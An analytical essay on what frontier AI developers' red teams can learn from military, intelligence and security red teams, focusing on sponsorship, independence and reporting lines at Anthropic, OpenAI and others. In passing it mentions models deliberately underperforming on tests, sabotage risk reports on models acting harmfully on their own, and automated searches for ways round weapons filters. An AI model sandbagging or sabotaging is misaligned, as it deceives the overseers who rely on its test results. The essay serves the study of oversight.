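# What AI developers' red teams can learn from military, intelligence and security red teams

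## What red teams are and what made earlier ones work

A red team is a group that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans, systems or assumptions, often by acting as an adversary. Armies use red teams to play the enemy in exercises and to find weaknesses in war plans. Intelligence agencies use them to argue against their own analysts, and companies hire them to test whether an intruder could get into their buildings or networks. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have adopted the term and much of the practice. Their red teams look for dangerous capabilities and weak protections in a model, usually before its public release.

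Red teaming is older than its name. For several hundred years the Catholic Church kept a devil's advocate, an official who argued against candidates for sainthood, until Pope John Paul II largely abolished the post in the early 1980s. The "red" comes from the Soviet Red Army, the opponent in American war games of the 1960s. Micah Zenko, a foreign-policy researcher who wrote a book on red teams, gives this history in The Parallax's interview *Why cybersecurity's future may be in the hands of the devil's advocate*.

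Organisations have praised such critics more readily than they have given them a permanent place. After the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, William Colby, the US director of central intelligence, proposed a formal devil's advocate for American intelligence analysis. According to *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, an article on the CIA's website, the effort produced no new body or directive, but its lessons helped shape the Red Cell that the agency created after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

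### Why red teams fail, according to the Pentagon's advisers

Much of the later writing on red teams starts from the Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). The Board is a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice. Its chairman called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best". The report defines a red team broadly, as any group that an enterprise sets up to challenge that enterprise.

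The Board distinguished three types. A surrogate adversary plays an enemy or competitor, for instance as the opposing force in an exercise or as the attacker of a computer network. A devil's advocate criticises the organisation's assumptions and plans and sometimes offers alternatives; the Board's example was a 1998 commission on the ballistic missile threat, which examined the same data as the intelligence agencies and came to different conclusions. The last type is a source of independent judgment, often people with senior experience elsewhere, who act as a sounding board for the sponsor. (The sponsor is the senior person or body that commissions a red team, protects it and has the power to act on what it finds.)

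The Board named five typical causes of failure, and almost none of them concerns skill. A team may not take its assignment seriously; members of the Board's task force remarked that their own red teams had rarely received a clear objective. It may lose its independence by being "captured" by the bureaucracy, or give it up by guessing what the sponsor wants to hear. It may be so far removed from the decision that nobody needs to listen. It may have too little contact with "blue", the people who own the plan or system under challenge, and become just another outside critic, when the Pentagon already had plenty of unpaid ones. Or it may leak its findings and lose the confidence of the people who have to act on them, a warning that is in tension with public reporting on AI models. Skill comes up only in a supplement about surrogate adversaries, who can fail by imagining an enemy just like themselves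 or by being too weak to challenge blue.

Contact with blue keeps a red team relevant, but it is also how blue wins the red team over. The Board thought managing this trade-off was most of the difficulty.

The Board's attributes of successful red teams follow from that. It listed culture first, as possibly the most important, and remarked that the organisations most in need of red teams often have cultures hostile to them. Next came "top cover", meaning enough support, sometimes from the very top, for a team to raise unwelcome issues and for leaders to consider them seriously, even if they disagree. Top cover included independence with accountability, and a process through which leaders could act on findings in time. The Board also wanted robust interaction between red and blue teams, good timing, and unusually careful selection of staff, since many talented people lack the temperament. Leaders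 tend to call in a red team after they have spent the money, but a heavy-handed team that arrives too early can end work on a promising idea.

The Japanese navy's war games before the Battle of Midway, one of the Board's historical cases, combined several of these faults. Rear Admiral Ugaki, who presided, overruled the umpires when they ruled against his own side. Someone asked how the carrier force would respond if American carriers appeared on its flank, as they later did at Midway. The answer was vague, and nobody followed it up. Many officers left unhappy with the plan but kept quiet about it.

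### The programme that tried to find America's missile submarines

The Board's best example of a red team that lasted was the US Navy's SSBN Security Program, which looked for ways the Soviet Union might detect American nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs). Michael McHugh, who later managed the programme, recounts that a Pentagon task force tried in the late 1960s to judge how safe these submarines were and found that nobody knew enough to say. In October 1968 John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, proposed a separate budget line for the question. He wrote that if the same people worked on both hunting submarines and hiding them, they might drift towards one job to the detriment of the other.

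The Board attributed the programme's long life to seven principles:

- a strong and widely acknowledged national purpose;
- stable and adequate funding;
- highly competent people;
- access to the details of the target programme;
- independence to criticise;
- direct accountability to a senior official outside the submarine programme's management line, with the power to take corrective action;
- a strong relationship with the intelligence agencies, without subordination to them.

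*APL's Submarine Security Program* (1992), by Holmboe and Seymour, two engineers at the programme's main contractor, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes how the team worked. For each physical effect that might give a submarine away, the team explained why it might matter, listed what nobody yet understood about it, designed research to find out and usually ran tests at sea. If the effect could not be used to find a submarine, they documented the work and stopped. Otherwise, the Navy could change tactics, make engineering changes, use countermeasures or request more intelligence. The team judged threats by what the laws of physics permit, because intelligence could only cover what the Soviets had already done. Some investigations took ten years or more. After one investigation measured how visible a submarine's floating antenna was to radar, the Navy changed how crews used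 the antenna.

The programme was less independent than its seven principles suggest. Jerry Rozmus, a founding member, writes that until 1983 it was run by the Navy office that developed the submarines' missiles. The Laboratory had also belonged to the original Polaris missile team. The testers were therefore independent mainly of the submarine hunters, and had fairly close ties to the people whose weapon depended on a reassuring answer. Scrutiny from above offset this. The Secretary of Defense's office actively reviewed the work, the Defense Science Board provided technical oversight, and over 25 years the Board, the CIA and others carried out separate assessments. Rozmus says none of them ever refuted the programme's conclusions.

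Even a team with superb access and a decade for each question can fail to study the right questions. Rozmus admits in *SSBN Security* (1996) that the programme never properly evaluated what would happen if someone compromised its top-secret operational data. John Walker, a Navy man who spied for the Soviets, spent three years in the submarine operations centre in Norfolk.

### Zenko's principles and his second thoughts

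Zenko's book, *Red Team: How to Succeed by Thinking Like the Enemy* (2015), covers a wider range of fields, spanning intelligence, policing, computer security and business. *Red Team*, a teaching guide from the Council on Foreign Relations, the think tank where Zenko then worked, counts seventeen case studies and divides red teaming into simulations, vulnerability probes (attempts to break in) and alternative analyses (challenges to a plan or an estimate).

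Zenko's six principles overlap heavily with the Board's. The first is that the boss must buy in, which King, in a review of the book titled *Red Team*, thinks is probably the most important. As a warning, Zenko describes a red team in Afghanistan whose review General Stanley McChrystal took as an attempt to tell him how to run his war. The second principle is that a team must be outside and objective while also inside and aware, which is the same trade-off the Board described. The others are that red teamers should be fearless sceptics with some tact, that they should have a varied stock of methods, that leaders should be willing to hear bad news and act on it, and that organisations should limit how often they red-team. Cancian (2017), in another review titled *Red Team*, adds to the first principle that a red team is useless if leaders want it as cover for a decision they have already made.

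Six months after publication, Zenko was gloomier. He reported in *Five Red Team Insights for Leaders and Practitioners* that every senior leader he had met praised dissent in the abstract, but few saw any benefit in rewarding it. They believed they already knew what went on in their organisations, or that someone would warn them in time. They would let a red team examine operations but resisted having it examine the ideas behind them, and they preferred studying rivals to studying themselves. He thought these findings applied mainly to alternative analysis and were less useful for break-in tests. He had told The Parallax about other problems with those tests. Clients draw the scope so narrowly that the test is pointless, or somebody warns the staff beforehand and security improves for a week.

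*Five Things Every Leader Should Know About Red Teaming* (Zenko, 2025) advises leaders to use red teams early and rarely, to learn an organisation's culture before choosing a technique, and to distrust internal review meetings, which skilled advocates learn to manipulate. By 2025 Zenko was a partner at McChrystal's consulting firm.

### Six conditions

Put together, the Board's lists, the submarine programme and Zenko's principles yield six conditions that an outsider can check against almost any testing arrangement.

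| Condition | What it requires | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | A senior person or body commissions the team, protects it and can act on its findings | Offended managers starve the team of time and money, or leaders use it as cover |
| Independence | The people who own the plan or system do not control the team's questions or conclusions | Findings bend towards the answer the owners need |
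| Access | The team sees the details of its target and talks to the people who built it | Criticism that is shallow, or that insiders can wave away |
| Reporting line | Findings travel to someone outside the management line under test | Managers soften or bury bad news on its way up |
| Protection from co-option | Pay, careers and repeat work do not depend on pleasing the people under test | A team that began independent slowly adopts their views |
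| A process for acting on findings | Decision-makers must answer findings at a set point, in time to change course | Everyone listens politely and nothing happens |

Independence and protection from co-option are different because a team can be independent when it starts and lose that independence over three years of friendly meetings. The conditions leave out culture, the factor the Board itself favoured most, because an organisation chart doesn't show it. Culture can be judged indirectly by whether the sixth condition holds.

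Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, recalls what happened without the sixth condition at US Central Command, where she served on the red team. In 2013 the command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. Her team disputed both assumptions. The Afghan government fell in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until the end of 2024. At the time, planners accepted that the team might be right, but they had no procedure for drafting an alternative plan without an explicit order and did not have to show the commander alternatives. Gerber would require planners to explain in writing why they set aside a red team's finding, a rule she adapts from a 2015 directive on intelligence analysis.

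No controlled comparison supports any of the six conditions. The Board's task force drew on its members' experience and on cases it chose, and it had ties to its main example, the submarine programme. The Board had overseen that programme, and Foster, who wrote the founding memorandum, sat on the 2003 task force. Most of the programme's results remain secret, so outsiders cannot check them. Zenko conducted more than 200 interviews, but he conceded to The Parallax that nobody knows how to show that a red team has prevented an attack.

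The nearest thing to a test is a Marine officer's master's paper, *MEB and MEB Red Teams; Required Conditions and Placement Options* (Rega, 2013). It compared five military red teams against three conditions very close to the Board's, and seriously considered a rival explanation, that only the commander's interest and the team's access to him matter. Five cases can't really separate the two explanations, because a commander who wants a red team will tend to provide the other conditions too. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) found that intelligence agencies strongly promoted formal methods for challenging analysis but made little effort to measure whether those methods improved it.

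The accounts are also biased by who tells them. A red-teamer whose warning was not acted on is more likely to blame the listener or the process than to conclude that the warning was poor. Still, each condition addresses a failure that people inside these organisations saw, and the mechanisms are plausible. The six conditions are therefore a reasonable list of things to look for, but the evidence does not show that an arrangement with five of them is safer than one with four.

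### Who tests frontier AI models

Several kinds of people and organisations now do this work. An internal red team is made up of a developer's own employees, who look for dangerous capabilities, failures or weak safeguards in its models. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitors meant to stop a model from causing or assisting harm. Developers also bring in outside experts, who are individual specialists in fields such as biology, for a limited time. Independent evaluation organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models or review a developer's safety claims. Governments have their own institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An embedded assessor belongs to an outside organisation but works inside the developer, with access to some internal systems and staff.

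Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Outside testers often get an early checkpoint, which may differ from the model the public later uses. They may also get a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, even a harmful one, and so shows what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Some testers can read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. The only evidence that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test may appear there. When the developer releases the model, it publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's capabilities, tests and risks, often with a summary of what outside testers found.

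Developers do not call all of this red teaming. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of outside assessment and treats red teaming separately. In an independent evaluation, an outside group uses its own methods to test a model's capabilities, as METR did when it measured how long a task GPT-5 could complete. In a methodology review, outsiders check the developer's own tests. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and modify. It had retrained the model to estimate the worst that a malicious user could make of it, and few outsiders had the equipment to repeat that work. In expert probing, specialists try the model on realistic tasks from their own field and score the help it gives. For GPT-5, a panel of specialists worked through biological scenarios of their own and judged how much the model would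 help a novice. OpenAI uses "red teaming" more narrowly than any of these terms, to mean stress-testing particular safeguards and supplying data for building further evaluations.

The distinction is useful for planning tests, since someone good at attacking filters may be a poor judge of statistical method. It matters much less for the organisational question. Under the Defense Science Board's definition, all four count as red teaming when a developer arranges them to challenge its own work. OpenAI's red teamers are surrogate adversaries, its methodology reviewers are close to devil's advocates, and its independent evaluators supply outside judgment. The biologists do some of each, playing out a harmful project and then giving an opinion on it. Any of these groups can receive a vague assignment, see too little, grow too fond of the client or report to someone who has no power to delay a release.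 For the gpt-oss review, OpenAI recorded which of the reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the rest, which is a version of the remedy Gerber wants for war plans.

AI developers' red teams differ most from earlier ones in whom they serve. In a memorandum it drafted for the Secretary of Defense to sign, the Board insisted that red teams "are not an oversight function"; they serve the leader who commissions them. OpenAI wants its outside assessors both to inform its deployment decisions and to give other people grounds for trusting those decisions.

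## Who sponsors internal red teams and to whom they report

The submarine programme's testers reported to a senior official who was outside the submarines' chain of command and could order corrections. This arrangement suits an organisation as large as the Pentagon. The officials above the submarine programme had many other weapons to consider, and a bad finding about one did not threaten the whole department.

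A frontier developer often has one main product, so the management line responsible for its models runs all the way up to the chief executive. A red team that reports to the chief executive has a powerful sponsor but is still inside that line. Only the board of directors, or a body that appoints the board, is properly outside it, and directors learn most of what they know from management. A developer that wants to copy the submarine rule therefore has to choose between a sponsor close enough to the work to act quickly and one with no stake in launching the model. Anthropic and OpenAI have each tried to get some of both advantages.

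### Anthropic's Frontier Red Team

The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what Anthropic's models can do in areas such as hacking. Logan Graham was leading it in July 2026, according to Revell's *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* (2026). The team reportedly used to be part of the company's policy side. Anthropic then combined it with two groups that study AI's effects on society and the economy to form the Anthropic Institute. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) dates this reorganisation to 11 March 2026. The institute was put under Jack Clark, a co-founder who became Head of Public Benefit. Public Policy, which promotes the company's positions on matters such as export controls, is a separate organisation under Sarah Heck.

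The team therefore reports to Clark, whose job is neither to ship models nor, at least by title, to lobby. Because he is a co-founder, a product manager would also find it hard to pressure him. This arrangement largely meets the first half of the submarine rule but not the second, because Clark has no formal power to order a correction. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and on the plans that depend on it, belongs to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy.

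The move also raises the question of whom the team works for. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes the team's mission as producing evidence of emerging risks for decision-makers in national security, policy and industry. The Institute's research agenda, which Anthropic (2026) published in May, includes questions that will drive much of the team's work, such as whether AI favours attackers or defenders in computer security and biology, what a Cold War-style hotline would look like for a crisis involving AI, and how insurers could price the risks. These questions are useful, but a team could study them for years without ever delaying or blocking a launch.

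Anthropic expects the Institute to influence the company as well. Its example is Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners access to a model called Mythos Preview for defensive security work. Anthropic says the Institute's analyses of cyber threats informed the project. If so, red-team findings affected who could use a powerful model. That would be a substantial result, but the account comes from the company itself.

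Better evidence comes from before the reorganisation. Hvylya, a news site summarising a TIME investigation, reports that five members of the team were at a conference in February 2025 when they learned the results of a controlled trial, which suggested that a forthcoming version of Claude could help terrorists make biological weapons. They spent hours going through the data in a hotel room and still could not tell whether the product was safe. Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days. The company waited even though the testers had no proof of danger, which suggests that they could reach decision-makers quickly and that their doubts were taken seriously. It was a fairly mild test of a sponsor, though, since the company only had to delay a release.

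Another possible audience for the Institute is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is closer to the official in the submarine rule than Clark is. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and no product launch to protect. According to Anthropic, the Trust can elect members of the board and over time appoint a majority of them. The company developed the Institute's agenda partly with the Trust and expects the Institute's work to become an important input to it. But the trustees' power is slow and indirect, and choosing directors is a poor way to correct a model that is about to go on sale.

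### The team that criticises Anthropic's own arguments

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team writes critiques of the company's risk reports, which set out how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are and why it is going ahead with them. This makes the team a devil's advocate in the Defense Science Board's scheme.

The team's first published critique was part of a trial run. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, defined as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review, and METR wrote an outside one. Both sets of reviewers saw evidence that the public report leaves out, and the report went through several rounds of revision with them. Both agreed with the report's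 estimate of the risk but doubted some of its argument and evidence.

According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the internal team had all the information the report's writers had, checked their facts, ran its own analysis of many of the results and wrote up its objections. The writers did not accept all of them. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but chose to publish the critiques alongside the report and responded to some of the points in an appendix.

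This access is about as good as internal red teams get. The arrangement also guards against managers softening the critique before publication. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that METR received an unredacted draft of the internal review and later the edited version meant for publication, so an outsider could compare them. Anthropic has kept the team in the process since then. It removed some passages from the public version of its 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview but gave them to the Stress-Testing team.

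The team's independence is harder to establish. Bowman, the lead author of the report under review, called it independent. The reviewers and authors work for the same company in the same small field, and the company's Alignment Science blog published the work of both. They may well be frank with each other, but reviewers in this position risk being co-opted, and it would take several years to see whether their critiques were becoming gentler.

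The pilot also had low stakes. Anthropic (2025) noted that Opus 4 had not crossed the capability threshold at which its policy required such a report. The model was released in May 2025 and the report followed in October, so no criticism in it could have affected the release. Bowman estimated that the work took about six months. Most of that time went to finding out who would notice if the model did something odd and how quickly they would respond, which required talking to hundreds of people.

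By July 2026 Anthropic had turned the trial into a regular procedure. Its specialists assess the risks and draft the report. They then ask widely within the company for feedback on weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and usually ask some trusted outsiders too. The draft and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide and then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Trust.

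People outside the management line therefore hear the critics' views, which many of the military red teams could not count on, but they hear them only after the decision. The procedure makes an exception when a major part of the case for going ahead is that the developer's models add little to the danger, given what competitors are already doing. The board and the Trust must then approve the report themselves. This exception is sensible, because any company in a race will find that argument tempting.

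Anthropic gives a lot of responsibility to one person, its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions on developing and deploying models, makes sure the scaling policy has enough resources, interprets the policy where it is unclear, and receives reports that someone has broken it. If a report concerns the officer, a board member also receives it. Under the submarine programme's principles, criticism would go to someone other than the person whose earlier approval might be in question. However, an officer who knows the models well and can stop one immediately may be more useful than a distant official who has to ask management what a finding means.

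The timing of risk reports is also a weakness, because they appear every three to six months rather than with each model. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. But when it starts using a model internally between reports, the next report may examine that decision only in retrospect. Anthropic's staff are often the first people to use a powerful model, so the company can make some of the decisions that most need a critic before the critic has a report to review.

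Early evidence is mixed on whether the new procedure produced better arguments. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report about models automating research and development, and did not think that the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. The company's internal reviewers may have missed the problem, or they may have raised it and been overruled, which would reflect worse on the reporting line. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, welcomed the reports but observed that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

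In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report, according to its list of changes to the policy. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used this power for the August report, and thought it should next time. This one case proves little about the trustees, but an outside official with the power to intervene is useful only if they sometimes use it.

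### OpenAI's advisory group and its changing leaders

OpenAI set up a Preparedness team in December 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its models, and two heads of the team left the role in less than a year and a half. According to Obsolete's April 2025 article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, the company reassigned Aleksander Mądry to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in the spring of 2025 to do hands-on work on healthcare. OpenAI announced neither change publicly at the time. Meanwhile, it had divided the preparedness work among separate teams for capabilities, evaluations and protective measures. The company advertised for a new head of preparedness at the end of 2025 and filled the post early in 2026.

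One former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. This is one anonymous opinion, and former employees of a company in turmoil are not a neutral sample. But it matters who holds such power, because a tester's finding will not be acted on if the one manager who could force a discussion has just moved to another department.

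By 2025, OpenAI instead had a committee of its own staff, the Safety Advisory Group, which had taken over all the governance of this work, including judging which protective measures a model needed. Its chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years. Chairs serve one-year terms, and a spokesperson said the rotation was meant to balance continuity with fresh perspectives. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the group makes recommendations to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, who makes the final decision.

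Rotation should make co-option harder, because nobody stays for many years and grows comfortable. It also weakens the chair, since someone with four months left has limited ability to fight a vice-president over a launch and will need another job in the same company. The Defense Science Board valued red teams partly as a hedge against inexperienced leaders, because Pentagon officials tend to stay in post only briefly. Giving the person who hears the red team a short term as well repeats that problem. A longer, non-renewable term might have kept most of the benefit of rotation.

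OpenAI does have a body outside the management line, the board's Safety and Security Committee. When the company created it in May 2024, its members included chief executive Sam Altman and several senior employees, among them Mądry and the chief scientist, so it could hardly act as a check on management. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and board member, would chair the committee and that Altman was no longer a member. This brought it much nearer to the submarine programme's rule. The framework allows the committee to review management's decisions and the board to reverse them.

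It is less clear how well findings get from testers to the committee. OpenAI's 2025 framework did not name the advisory group's members. A former employee wrote to Obsolete that information about safety procedures had been so compartmentalised that people inside the company could not tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it. If that was typical, many testers could not have known whether their findings had reached anyone.

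Resources are another sign of how firmly a sponsor supports a team. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future models smarter than people, never got the computing power the company had promised, according to Fortune reporting that Obsolete cites. It was not a red team in the narrow sense, but computing power is a good part of the funding for anyone who studies large models.

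David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's public safety reports, which presented its test results, also resigned in the autumn of 2026, in the same week that the company dismissed three safety researchers. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes his argument that culture matters more than rules and laws. The Defense Science Board had also put culture first.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

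According to Google's technical reports on its Gemini models from 2024 onwards, the people developing a model run their own safety tests during training. A group outside the development team then runs what Google calls assurance evaluations, usually at important milestones. This group keeps its test questions secret from the developers and gives them only general findings. One reason for the secrecy is that developers who knew the questions could, even unintentionally, train a model to pass that particular test.

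At Google DeepMind, test results go to internal review bodies. As of 2025 the main one was the Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim. A separate AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, advised on risks from much more capable future systems. Councils of senior executives can order corrections, but they are also part of management. This makes the reviewers less independent than the testers, who are well separated from the developers.

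Microsoft's AI Red Team, formed in 2018, is closer to a central service. Its members published *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* in January 2025. Most of those products were applications built on a model rather than new frontier models. Because it tests many products for many groups, the team depends less on the goodwill of any one group, which gives it some protection from co-option. But it also has to move on quickly, so it can't adopt the submarine programme's habit of spending ten years on a question. The paper, which is mainly about method, warns against treating red teaming as a set of standard benchmark scores. It also argues that automated tools can widen the search but can't replace people with specialist knowledge and an understanding of other cultures.

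Meta and xAI have disclosed less about their internal testers. Their 2025 safety frameworks mostly cover the risks and thresholds they would consider. xAI said it would assign an owner to each risk. An owner helps get repairs done but is not an independent critic of how the company handles the risk.

The table sets out the paths for the teams whose position is reasonably clear.

| Team | Parent division | Who hears its findings | Who decides |
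|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team (2026) | Anthropic Institute, under the Head of Public Benefit | Company leaders, outside policymakers and, increasingly, the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, Alignment Stress-Testing (2025–26) | Alignment research | Authors of the risk report, then the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, then the board and Trust | The same two officials; the board and Trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on what competitors are doing |
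| OpenAI, preparedness work (2025) | Several teams | Safety Advisory Group, with oversight by the board's Safety and Security Committee | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind, assurance evaluators (2024–25) | A group outside model development | Internal review councils; developers get general findings only | Internal governance bodies |
| Microsoft, AI Red Team (2025) | Central team serving many product groups | The groups whose products it tests | Not covered in the team's published account |

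At Anthropic and OpenAI, where the reporting route is clearest, an executive responsible for the company's commercial success makes ordinary release decisions. People outside management can intervene only if they choose to.

### Choosing testers and deciding where they sit

The Defense Science Board expected most red team members to serve temporarily. It suggested choosing some for their potential, because people who had served on red teams often called it the best training they ever had. Temporary members return to their ordinary jobs knowing how a critic thinks, and they have less time to become compliant or bitter. AI developers have mostly built standing teams, whose members accumulate rare skills. OpenAI's rotating chair is a partial exception, since it changes who listens to the testers but leaves the testers in place.

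Standing employees' pay can give them a financial interest in the developer they critique. Anthropic does not allow outside reviewers of its risk reports to have a financial interest in the company. Employees who hold its shares could not meet that standard, however honest they are. Developers need not stop using employees, since nobody else knows the systems so well, but an internal critique and an outside one are different kinds of evidence, even when they reach the same conclusion.

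AI developers can have their red teams work beside the people who build the models or apart from them. The US missile defence programme tried both, and the Defense Science Board described the results. One kind of red team worked out what countermeasures an enemy might build, with hardly any contact with the programme's engineers, and its products tended to have little effect on the programme. A second kind looked for weaknesses in the actual system, which required a constant and detailed exchange of information with the engineers. The Board's impression was that the agency running the programme, despite good intentions, found this exchange very hard to keep up. The agency's director eventually brought in a prominent third group, a "white team", to make the two sides talk to each other.

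The same programme also had a red team that was deliberately denied classified information. For each mission, a new group of about half a dozen young officers and civilians with recent engineering degrees received a problem and designed countermeasures with commercial software and ordinary machine tools. They often built the countermeasures, and several worked in flight tests. This was a clever way to find out what an unsophisticated enemy could do, but the Board could not tell whether the programme had much influence on missile defence. So a successful demonstration doesn't guarantee that decision-makers will listen, especially when the red team's members are junior and replaced after each mission.

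Anthropic's teams vary widely in how closely they work with the people whose work they test. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes a single team that both trains Claude to be honest and harmless and tests whether it is. People who find a fault can therefore fix it the same week, but the team is also partly marking its own work, which is presumably one reason for having Stress-Testing as well. Bowman gave an example of a problem that an outsider with access only to the model would not have found. While preparing the sabotage report, his colleagues noticed a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that turned out to matter for two or three of the nine routes to catastrophe they were studying.

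Developers may soon need fewer people for some of this work. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways round its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting such weaknesses. The company declared the goal met in October in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, after doing its own comparison of an automated system with bounties that had run from April to September. Automation removes one source of co-option, a tester's worry about their next job, but employees still choose what the system looks for, judge its results and decide whom to tell.

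### A red team that could reach the top

Israel is the hardest case for anyone who trusts reporting lines to make a red team effective. After the surprise attack of October 1973, which began the war that also prompted Colby's proposal in Washington, Israeli military intelligence created a permanent devil's-advocate unit, which the CIA did not do. According to a 2007 Brookings Institution paper by Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, the unit was staffed by experienced officers who had a reputation for original thinking and were respected by the analysts they criticised. Their memos went directly to the director of military intelligence and the country's main decision-makers. They also wrote about dramatic changes for the worse that the rest of the defence establishment thought unlikely.

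This arrangement meets nearly all of the Board's requirements on paper, yet the service failed to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to Israeli press reports, the unit circulated warnings in the preceding weeks that challenged the common belief that Hamas was deterred and wanted calm, but the leadership did not change its assessment. The public evidence is mostly these reports, so it is hard to judge how specific or urgent the warnings were.

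If the reports are right, one explanation is that leaders received the memos but didn't have to act on them. Gerber's red team at Central Command had the same problem. Another is that a permanent devil's advocate becomes easy to discount. Readers know its job is to disagree, so its disagreement tells them little about whether a particular danger is real. A third is that such a unit produces many warnings, most of them about things that never happen, and after a disaster somebody can nearly always find a memo that was right. Without knowing how often the unit was wrong, we can't say that ignoring the warning was unreasonable at the time.

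The remedy depends on the explanation. A duty to reply in writing would address the first. Rotating people through the unit might help with the second, if readers came to see its members as ordinary colleagues with a specific worry. The third is a problem of evidence, and the unit needed a way to check its suspicion, such as directing agents or sensors to look for signs that the accepted view was wrong.

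Testers of AI models have an advantage here, because they can often run the experiment. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team held up a release with the results of a controlled trial, which are harder to dismiss than a memo. The Stress-Testing team is more like the Israeli unit, because much of its work is critiquing other people's arguments. For such a team, the duty to reply matters most. The 2025 sabotage report answered some of the team's objections in writing. Anthropic's 2026 procedure requires the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to pass the internal feedback on to the board and the Trust, but not to answer it.

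## How outside testers are chosen and paid

A developer's own testers depend on it for salaries, shares and promotions. Outside testers depend on it less, but the developer usually decides whom to invite, what to ask them and how much to pay them. Each of these decisions can influence the findings it receives.

### From the invitation to the contract

OpenAI's *Red Teaming Network* was an open call for outside experts, with a deadline of 1 December 2023. The company had previously picked experts separately before each major launch, and it now wanted a standing list. The call named 26 fields, including chemistry, child safety, finance and linguistics. OpenAI looked for proven expertise, no conflicts of interest, and people from a range of countries and backgrounds. It did not require experience with AI.

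A place on the list did not guarantee work. OpenAI chose members for each project, told applicants that even five hours a year would be useful, and promised to pay for time spent on projects. Members worked under non-disclosure agreements, and some of the work could stay confidential indefinitely. Someone who works five hours a year for a company is unlikely to depend on its money, which is good protection from co-option, but they will also know little about the model or how the company makes decisions.

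According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's staff first decide which risks to test, based on early results and on where they expect the model to have improved. They then look for testers with matching expertise. For GPT-4, they gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, they gave more weight to misinformation and bias.

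Next, the staff choose which version of the model the testers will use and write instructions for them. These may describe the model and its safeguards, name the risks that matter most and explain how to record results. Testers in an exploratory campaign can try whatever they like, but in a more structured one the staff fix the topics and the imagined attacker in advance. Testers typically record what they asked, what the model produced, how serious they think the problem is and why. OpenAI's staff then compare the findings with company policy and turn some of them into automated tests for later models. For example, testers of GPT-4o found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, and OpenAI used their data to build a safeguard against this and a test for it.

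This process gives the developer a lot of control over the questions. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on how to organise outside audits of AI, criticises an audit of the company Pymetrics because Pymetrics had helped decide what the auditors would ask. Ahmad and colleagues reasonably argue that OpenAI's staff see the first results and know best what is new in a model, and that outside experts help to narrow or widen the list of topics. Still, experts who arrive after the staff have set the priorities will find it harder to notice a risk that nobody at the company has thought of. A developer could reduce this problem by reserving part of each campaign for questions that the testers choose.

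Avoiding conflicts of interest is also harder than the open call suggests. The people best able to test a model often have research or businesses of their own, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that seeing a model early can give them an unfair advantage over rivals. Early access therefore compensates testers even when they receive no money. Ahmad and colleagues also expect that as models improve, testers will need to know more to judge whether an answer is dangerous. That would shrink the pool of suitable people and make it harder to exclude those with something to gain.

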